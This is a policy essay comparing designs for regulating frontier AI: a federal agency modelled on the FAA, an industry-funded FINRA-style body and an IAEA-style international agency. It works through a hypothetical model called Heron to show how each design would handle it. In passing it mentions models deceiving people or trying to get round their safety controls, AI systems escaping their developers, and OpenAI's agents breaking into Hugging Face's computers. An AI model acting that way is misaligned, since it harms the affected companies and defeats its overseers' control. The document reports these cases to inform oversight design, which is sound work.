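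Hashim (2026) gives a critical account of these provisions in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He cites Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, who pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the draft, evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and the Commerce Department would never gain the power to set standards for them or to define a safe model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, does provide for evaluator standards or licences.

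Hashim also objected that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He concluded that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. His criticism looks justified about the blocking power. The FAA grounded the 787 within hours of the second battery failure, without having to persuade a judge first. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security. After the criticism, Cimino said that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

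### What the November essay added

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, about a month before Democrats were to take control of both houses of Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought the change could revive legislation that had largely stalled, though the White House might not welcome it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for a federal law. The first two, risk assessments and outside testing, continue the June plan. The third would place evaluators inside the companies. Amodei had proposed this in September, citing bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own employees. These evaluators would have much the same access as staff and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. That would partly make up for the lack of an equivalent to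 the FAA's production certificate.

The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The fifth concerns the pace of frontier development as a whole. The plan would also let the government block training it considered too risky.

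The FAA has no equivalent of the speed limit, because a prototype airliner can't help design its successor. An AI model can be useful, and perhaps dangerous, inside the company long before any customer sees it, and a regulator that checked only public releases would miss that internal use. A ninety-day wait would help only if evaluators examined the model during it. Otherwise it would merely delay the problem.

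Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but of 14 days rather than 90. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted the difference, citing Reuters, and added that the company would also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait suggests how far Anthropic is willing to go alone. A company that waited 90 days while its competitors didn't would probably fall behind, which is an argument for a law.

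The November essay treats the role of the states differently from the October draft. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Both provisions are safeguards against a lenient agency, like those in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

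### An imaginary model, from training to recall

Suppose Congress passes the June framework, chooses the version in which the agency must go to court, and adds the November principles. A company with $3 billion in annual AI revenue plans a model called Heron, with two trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 2 × 10¹² × 4 × 10¹³, or 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 48 times the compute threshold, and the company also passes the revenue test, so the law covers it.

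The company can begin training without a licence, but it must first publish a safety framework and secure its computers. Embedded evaluators watch the training, and the government can try to stop it if they report something alarming.

Training ends on 1 March. Heron is much better at AI research than the company's previous model, so the waiting period applies. If the period starts on 1 March, the engineers can't use Heron to build its successor until 30 April under a 60-day rule, or 30 May under a 90-day rule. Anthropic's voluntary period would have ended on 15 March.

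Meanwhile the company tests Heron for the four risks. An outside evaluator finds that a persistent user can get serious help from it with a biological weapon. The company adds a filter, and the evaluator publishes its opinion that the filter is too weak. Such a dispute would keep an aircraft on the ground, but the company needs nobody's approval to release Heron and does so on 1 June.

The agency reads the evaluator's review and decides it has grounds to act. Because the danger seems imminent, it issues a provisional order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic suggests such orders for emergencies. The company switches Heron off.

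If Congress had passed the October draft instead, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that Heron imminently threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. An evaluator's opinion that a filter was weak might well not have been enough.

The outcome is worse if thieves copy Heron's weights in May. The company has 15 days after discovering the theft to tell the agency, and by then the copy could be anywhere. A recall can't retrieve it, so the security rules may be a more important part of the plan than the blocking power, though they get much less attention.

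### Other designs for a public agency

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, favours an independent agency modelled on the NRC, which differs from the FAA mainly in that it issues its licence before construction. An AI agency that followed this pattern closely would license training runs before they began, so the company behind Heron would have had to apply before training the model.

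That suits dangers that arise inside a company, but the agency would have to judge a model that didn't yet exist. Amodei accepts that stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons more than it resembles aircraft. In June he thought it was too early for such rules, but in November he moved some way toward them by asking for a power to block training.

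Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulations in the Obama White House, has proposed an AI Regulatory Commission. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) sets out the design in 16 brief notes, which he calls preliminary and tentative. He prefers five members to a single head, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand reports, write rules and impose fines, and the courts could review its rules and penalties. It might also have to report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation.

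Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but recent Supreme Court decisions make that unlikely. He suggests that the president could instead publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause. No court could enforce the promise, so it would offer little protection against a president determined to interfere.

Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license companies and whether they should pay for it, but he would let it issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably with court review. This is closer to the FAA's power to ground a fleet than anything in Anthropic's October draft, because the commission could act first and defend its decision afterwards.

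Ramzanali and Lenhart think an agency for frontier models alone would be too narrow. They base this on "regulatory debt", the problems that build up when a government handles new technology with laws written for other purposes. AI companies train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on rented cloud computers, and reach customers through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets, and a few large companies dominate them.

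They therefore want one expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect personal data, and prepare for future technologies. A broader agency would deal with more companies, which might make it harder for a few AI developers to dominate its attention. It would also know more about the cloud providers and platforms behind them. But it would take on several of the most contested subjects in technology policy at once, and a bill to create it would draw opposition from far beyond the AI industry. Congress could start with frontier models and widen the agency's authority later, though Ramzanali and Lenhart have reason to doubt that the second step would ever happen.

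### Why a public agency and not a private one

The best argument for a public agency is that it can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. A private body can expel a member, but expulsion hurts only if a law or the market makes membership necessary, and the most reckless developer is the least likely to join voluntarily. An agency can demand documents from that developer, fine it and, if the statute allows, take its model out of use.

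Competition between the companies is another reason for a federal agency. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between AI companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, but a company that obeys a public rule has made no such agreement. A government agency can also use classified intelligence about foreign hackers or biological weapons, which it couldn't freely share with an industry-run body.

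Another argument for a federal agency concerns who should decide how much risk the public must accept. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei is sincere. The companies earn the profits from a release, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who never bought anything from them. A public agency at least answers to the courts and elected representatives.

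A government agency could still be misused. Amodei worries that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and a president who can dismiss the head of an agency can also pressure it to favour one company or punish another. A public agency may also struggle to match the industry's salaries, a problem that Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body is partly meant to avoid.

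## The case for an industry-funded body supervised by government, on the model of FINRA

American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, FINRA, which can therefore offer its staff more than a government salary. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI, and it soon emerged that the Treasury had been working on one too. The idea attracted people who rarely agree about regulation, including some who had opposed any licensing of AI. But FINRA draws most of its power from federal statutes, and no comparable statutes exist for AI.

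### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

A firm that trades securities for customers must join FINRA and register its brokers there. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a brokerage can't choose a more lenient regulator the way a company can choose which stock exchange to list its shares on. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, according to *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, an article by its chief executive, Robert Cook. Industry fees cover its budget of about $1.3 billion.

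FINRA's examiners review a firm's records and check how it supervises its brokers and treats its customers. When they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm has nowhere else to register, so expulsion usually puts it out of business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) counts FINRA among the few self-regulatory organisations that write rules, enforce them and judge the cases.

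The SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs the SEC's approval after public comment, which often takes a few months.

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 governors, made up of the chief executive, ten industry governors and 11 to 14 public governors, who come from outside the industry. The public governors therefore outnumber the industry governors by at least one.

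This arrangement took decades to develop. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) traces it to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use".

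In 1975, after the private bodies had left gaps in their policing, Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and penalties. The SEC can also enforce federal securities law against a brokerage directly, regardless of what FINRA does. "Self-regulation" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a system in which membership is compulsory and a federal agency can overrule the private body.

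### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, with a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from the industry, and the body would need a lot of it to hire first-rate researchers and test models on a large scale with enough computing power.

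The body would pick a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain levels would count as "Frontier-class", whether or not it was American and whether its weights were open or closed. Models that scored lower, for instance some from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

This definition would cover a small company that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, which Anthropic's revenue and spending tests could miss. But a developer might not know whether the rules applied until training was over. Hassabis expects companies to want the label for its prestige. That seems plausible while review is voluntary, but once a bad result could keep a model off the market, a company near the threshold would have a reason to score just below it.

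At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safety controls. The US national laboratories and other federal agencies would help where national security was involved. Companies would help to design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train a model to do well on them without making it any safer.

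Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The plan would then be stricter about releases than Anthropic's framework. Hassabis says the change to mandatory testing could come "quickly", but doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

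The timing also leaves a gap. Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, finished training on 1 March and went on sale on 1 June. Under Hassabis's plan, the reviewers would have received it on 2 May at the earliest. By then, the company's engineers could have spent two months using Heron to build its successor.

Under Hassabis's plan, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough. FINRA has no comparable role, since it is not expected to hold back the whole brokerage business. This part of the plan would most need a law behind it, because coordination among competitors carries antitrust risk.

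### The Treasury's plan, and what became of it

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the story, describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting the standards. Officials hoped it would satisfy both the AI companies, which were annoyed by June's improvised restrictions, and the Wall Street firms, which were worried about AI-assisted hacking.

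The report left open what the tests would cover, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, which makes it the obvious supervisor. But the SEC regulates securities. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies, and the SEC doesn't normally judge whether even a listed company's products are safe.

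The idea gained support quickly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Altman called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Sacks, who generally opposes anything like a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. But the proposal was vague on the points most likely to divide them, such as when review would become compulsory, which makes their agreement less significant.

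By September the plans were less clear. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, described the Treasury's body as reporting to a Treasury official rather than to the SEC. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

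In the accord that Trump and the companies signed two weeks later, each company instead promised to hire its own auditor, and no shared body would test the models. By early December 2026, neither the Treasury nor the three companies had created a body like FINRA for AI.

### Why let the industry pay

The most practical argument for an industry-funded body is that it could pay market wages without asking Congress for a pay exception or annual funding. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, about twice the top of the federal government's ordinary pay scale. The body could also buy the computing time that large tests require. This would partly address Blumenthal's fear in 2023 that the companies would easily outmaneuver an AI agency.

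Speed is another advantage. When developers release new models every few months, a test can become useless within a year because every new model passes it. Hassabis would have the body revise its tests perhaps every quarter. Thomas would copy FINRA's two tracks for new rules. A new benchmark could take effect at once, though a supervising agency could suspend it. A major rule would go through public comment and agency review, with a legal deadline of months instead of years.

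The body could also start before Congress acts. Companies don't need a statute to share a model with testers they trust, and a trial period would show which tests worked before they became compulsory. Congress has passed little on frontier models, so the ability to start without it may be the plan's greatest advantage.

But a voluntary start gives up much of what makes FINRA effective. Thomas, a Harvard law student, sees the main problem as a race in which a company that spends longer on safety loses customers to one that doesn't. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee because competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI's cuts to testing time before release. A voluntary body can't stop that race, because the company most willing to neglect safety can refuse to join.

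Thomas would therefore have Congress pass a statute creating a supervising agency and requiring every large AI developer to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that included every major American developer except xAI when he wrote in April 2026. A company whose model scored too high on a test of biological risk would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. The statute would also let members agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law.

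An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has thousands. Thomas admits that each member would have far more influence over it than an ordinary brokerage has over FINRA, so he would add independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. He also thinks a dozen companies would be easier to watch, since a fraud like Bernard Madoff's can go unnoticed among thousands of firms. Both points seem right, because a small membership makes it harder for one company to hide something from the regulator but easier for the companies to control the regulator together.

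### Who sets the standard

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, broadly welcomed the idea but thought its success would depend on how five design questions were answered. Two of them had been senior AI officials, at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They wrote within ten days of Hassabis's essay, while the White House was still considering the Treasury's plan.

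The authors first considered independence. Companies that pay for their own evaluation resemble the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by giving public governors a majority on its board, but the authors warned that these governors can acquire conflicts of interest of their own and drift from the public's priorities.

FINRA's board may now lose its public majority, which dates back to 1996, when the SEC found that NASD had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly and that Nasdaq dealers had too much influence over NASD. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported that FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November 2026 to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The smallest board under the proposal would have 13 members: the chief executive, seven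 industry governors and five public ones. The industry could also hold a majority on the nominating and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee.

FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff, not the board, control enforcement decisions. These arguments are serious, but the request shows that even a safeguard imposed after a scandal can be renegotiated 30 years later, when few people outside the industry are paying attention. If an AI law copied FINRA's present board, it would be better to write the public majority into the statute.

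Instead of relying on the board, Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts and fund each separately. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go towards deciding what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. The RAND Corporation, for example, could contribute its experience of classified research and work with a civil-liberties group. This would protect the standards better than adding a few public governors, but Congress or charities would probably have to pay for writing the standards.

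Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cites accounting as evidence that an industry can fund a standard-setting body without controlling it. The board that writes international accounting standards began in 1973 as a professional club. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it separated from the industry that funded it. Its members left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The example supports creating a separate body to write AI standards, though accounting standards also depend on outside auditors and on governments that require companies to follow them.

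Access raises a similar problem. Companies now let outsiders test models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and they can refuse to. Nguyen and colleagues would put access and funding in the same multi-year contracts, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. The contracts would cover models used only inside the company, which would close the two-month gap in the Heron example.

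Their remaining questions concern secrecy, measurement and legitimacy. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies, and its tests would soon produce information that nobody could safely publish. The authors suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details for the government. Because the science of testing is immature, they would have the body certify a company's processes and continuing checks, and call early results provisional. That fits badly with Hassabis's plan to make every model pass a test before sale. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since foreigners may not trust a body funded by American companies, and many Americans care about jobs and privacy as much as weapons.

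### Law underneath

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could do part of the job but does not accept that it could replace public oversight. He worries that the wrong design would lock in a system that benefits a few large companies and their investors.

An AI body would have less federal law behind it than FINRA does. When FINRA punishes a broker for fraud, Congress has already made securities fraud illegal, and the SEC or a prosecutor can bring a case if FINRA doesn't. No federal statute defines when an AI model is too dangerous to release. An AI body would have to write that rule itself while taking money from the companies the rule covered, and no other federal agency would have clear authority to step in if the rule was too weak. Congress could solve much of this problem by setting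 a basic safety duty and leaving the body to work out the tests.

Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) discusses the government's own review of models under the June executive order, but its criticisms apply at least as well to Hassabis's plan. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants reviewers to be truly independent of the developers and to have enough resources to keep up with them. It argues that a voluntary review by an agency that lacked resources or had absorbed the developers' point of view would leave companies racing for short-term profit, as they do now. An industry-funded body should have fewer problems with resources, but independence is harder to secure. Better Markets complained in 2020 that FINRA was too cautious in dealing with brokers who had long disciplinary records.

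Better Markets also warns of insider trading, a danger that most discussions of AI safety leave out. Anyone who learns 30 days early that a model is unusually good, or has failed its review, could make a lot of money on the stock market. Fairly ordinary rules would address this by banning reviewers from trading in the affected companies, limiting who sees the results and punishing leaks. Hassabis's essay doesn't mention such rules, which would have to cover outside contractors and the national laboratories as well as the body's own staff.

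### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private organisation. Courts have allowed private bodies to help with regulation as long as a public official has the final say, and FINRA's power to expel a member tests that limit.

FINRA wanted to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2024 that this was probably unconstitutional. The ruling was preliminary and did not strike down FINRA as a whole. Frazier explains the court's concern by noting that FINRA membership is hardly voluntary when expulsion can end a firm's business.

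An AI body that could keep a model off the American market would have a similar power. If it failed a model on the last day of a 30-day review, the company could argue that the decision shouldn't take effect until a federal agency had reviewed it. The agency would then need its own experts, and the process would lose some of the speed that made a private body attractive. Frazier expects a similar result whatever Congress does, because the courts may object if Congress leaves the body alone, and close supervision would slowly turn self-regulation into ordinary federal regulation, as happened with brokers.

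This problem is more a reason to design the body carefully than to give up on it. It barely arises while review is voluntary, because the body doesn't force anyone to do anything. If review later becomes mandatory, the law could set a short deadline for the agency's decision and specify whether a company may release the model in the meantime under temporary safeguards. A court might also be more lenient about a refusal that affects one model than about an order that closes a whole firm, though no court has yet had to decide this.

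Frazier himself would set up several small bodies instead of one large one. A private group of cybersecurity experts might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a group of biologists to the health department. The groups would do the testing, but the government would decide when to impose fines or block releases. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all the groups, partly to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient group. Unlike the SEC, each agency would already know its subject. But the plan handles loss of control less well, because no existing department specialises in AI systems that escape their developers.

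Government supervision has its own drawback. Gadinis points to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 that left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A president couldn't directly dismiss the private body's testers, but could dismiss the officials who approve its rules and hear appeals against its decisions.

### Examiners with a desk at the bank

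Finance also has a closer kind of supervision, in which teams of government examiners are assigned to the largest American banks all year round. The examiners read internal documents, question staff and follow problems as they develop. FINRA's examiners inspect most firms only periodically, and Hassabis's reviewers would see a model only shortly before its release.

Amodei cited the example of bank examiners in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed evaluators inside every leading AI company, common rules for the companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. The evaluators would come from outside organisations such as METR, check whether a company kept its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

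This would remove one weakness of a 30-day review, because an evaluator who was there in March would know how the engineers were using Heron long before it went on sale. Amodei proposed it mainly because it would also make an agreement to slow down easier to verify.

Karpf replied that bank examiners are there only because the government requires them, and that their work matters because banks can face large fines. A bank can't dismiss its examiners for finding something embarrassing. The government can also restrict a bank's business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had fixed its controls, and the limit lasted seven years. Anthropic's evaluators, as Amodei described them in September, were not backed by any such power, and the company could end the arrangement. Karpf thought they would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's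 books before Enron collapsed, than like bank examiners.

He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside those engineers, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

Karpf's point about penalties is convincing, and it applies equally to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. But it is more an argument against relying on invited evaluators than against having them. They can still notice things that an outsider would miss, and their reports would be useful to a regulator with the power to act. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that places evaluators inside the companies and lets the government block risky training. This would meet much of Karpf's objection but do less about pay. Government bank examiners also earn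 less than many of the bankers they supervise, and fines don't stop them from leaving to work for a bank.

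## The case for an international agency on the model of the IAEA

A US regulator could keep a dangerous foreign model off the American market, but it could not stop a company in Shanghai or Paris from building one. Many people who want a national regulator therefore want an international one too, and they usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the precedent. The IAEA has less power than it is reputed to have, and it gained some of that power only after its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme.

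### A grand plan and a modest one

The first proposal for controlling atomic energy went far beyond the IAEA. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

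The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were added, the reverse of Baruch's plan. His plan would have made it open its laboratories while only the United States had the bomb, while the Soviet plan would have made the United States disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Neither country would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

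The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which proposed that the nuclear powers share material for civilian use through a new agency. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957 and charged it with helping its members use nuclear technology and checking that none of this help went into weapons. A country had to accept inspectors only if it received a reactor or fuel through the agency.

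Inspections became much broader under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material, wherever it came from. In return these countries kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty.

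### How the inspectors count

Under a safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors compare a country's accounts of its nuclear material with what they find. They count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

The arithmetic is that of a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

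Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and ends with 517 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 3 kg is missing. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes.

To judge how much a gap matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The missing 3 kg is well below either amount. But a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has a margin of error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there depend heavily on the cameras and seals.

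Inspectors who find a problem report it to the director general, who informs the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can tell a country to fix the problem, and can vote that the country has broken its agreement. The Board then reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The agency can withdraw its help and suspend a member's privileges, but it can't fine anyone or shut a plant.

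The IAEA licenses no one and checks only whether governments have kept a promise about weapons, so a badly run reactor that was quite likely to melt down could still pass a safeguards inspection.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq passed its IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council found that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. Those routine visits had covered the material that Iraq declared but not the other buildings.

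The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must declare far more, including its uranium mines and production of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at short notice, often 24 hours, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work. The protocol took six years to arrive and remains voluntary, though around 140 countries have brought it into force.

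In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The country refused a special inspection, and the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the problem more than a decade before the test, so governments had time to respond.

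Iran's case began in 2002, when an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and a 2015 agreement gave inspectors unusually close access in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed the main enrichment sites.

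The IAEA estimated that Iran then held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and the agency lost track of a stockpile it had previously measured to a fraction of a kilogram. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the stalled war in Iran.

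The IAEA's record is better than it looks from the three worst cases. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The IAEA deserves only part of the credit, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also held countries back. But its inspections let neighbours who distrusted each other stay out of an arms race, and supporters of an AI agency hope to copy that.

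### How Altman's agency became a forum

Altman first cited the IAEA at the May 2023 Senate hearing. Six days later he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which predicted that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for AI far more capable than people. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits of them, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely companies could deploy them. Each country would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say.

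The power to restrict deployment goes well beyond any power the IAEA has. In that respect, the 2023 plan was closer to Baruch's failed proposal for an authority than to the IAEA.

Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI, and wanted it to respond rapidly when circumstances changed. The IAEA, however, took six years to react to Iraq. Altman also warned that concentrating the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin.

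On 17 June, five days after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, for lunch at their summit in France. They discussed Altman's idea for an international forum that would set standards for advanced models, possibly under American leadership. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who described a space for "the different democratic countries" and hoped that agreed standards would help them keep their access to frontier models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates financial regulators but can't give them orders.

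Altman set out his plan for a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. In the passages quoted by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". It would bring together government representatives and independent experts, and act as a check on the AI companies. Altman named the IAEA, global aviation rules and international financial standards as models.

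An inspectorate open to all states would work differently from Altman's forum. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the start, and the agency is useful largely because it inspects countries that other members distrust. Altman's forum would reward countries for good behaviour with access to American models. China has its own models, so losing access to OpenAI's would matter little to it, and Lehane's description suggests that it might not be invited anyway. The forum could do a lot to align the rules of America's allies, but it would do much less about a race between the United States and China.

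Altman's proposal does resemble Atoms for Peace, which also offered American technology in exchange for accepting rules. Access to a model may even be a better inducement than a reactor, because a company can switch off an account far more easily than a government can take back a reactor. The events of June showed how fast access can be cut off, but they also gave other governments a reason not to depend on American models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a policy meeting in July at which speakers said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. The forum has less to offer as more customers make that switch.

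Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the companies' proposal self-serving but useful, and advised governments to accept it only if they and civil society help write the standards and the result is enforceable. The commentary cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there.

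### The autumn of 2026

The question reached the UN General Assembly in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote on 14 September that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Two days later Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to lead the UN, told AFP that she wanted governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, and that this would need an agreement between the United States and China (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026).

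Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The OPCW is in one respect a better precedent than the IAEA, because the industry its inspectors deal with is mostly private.

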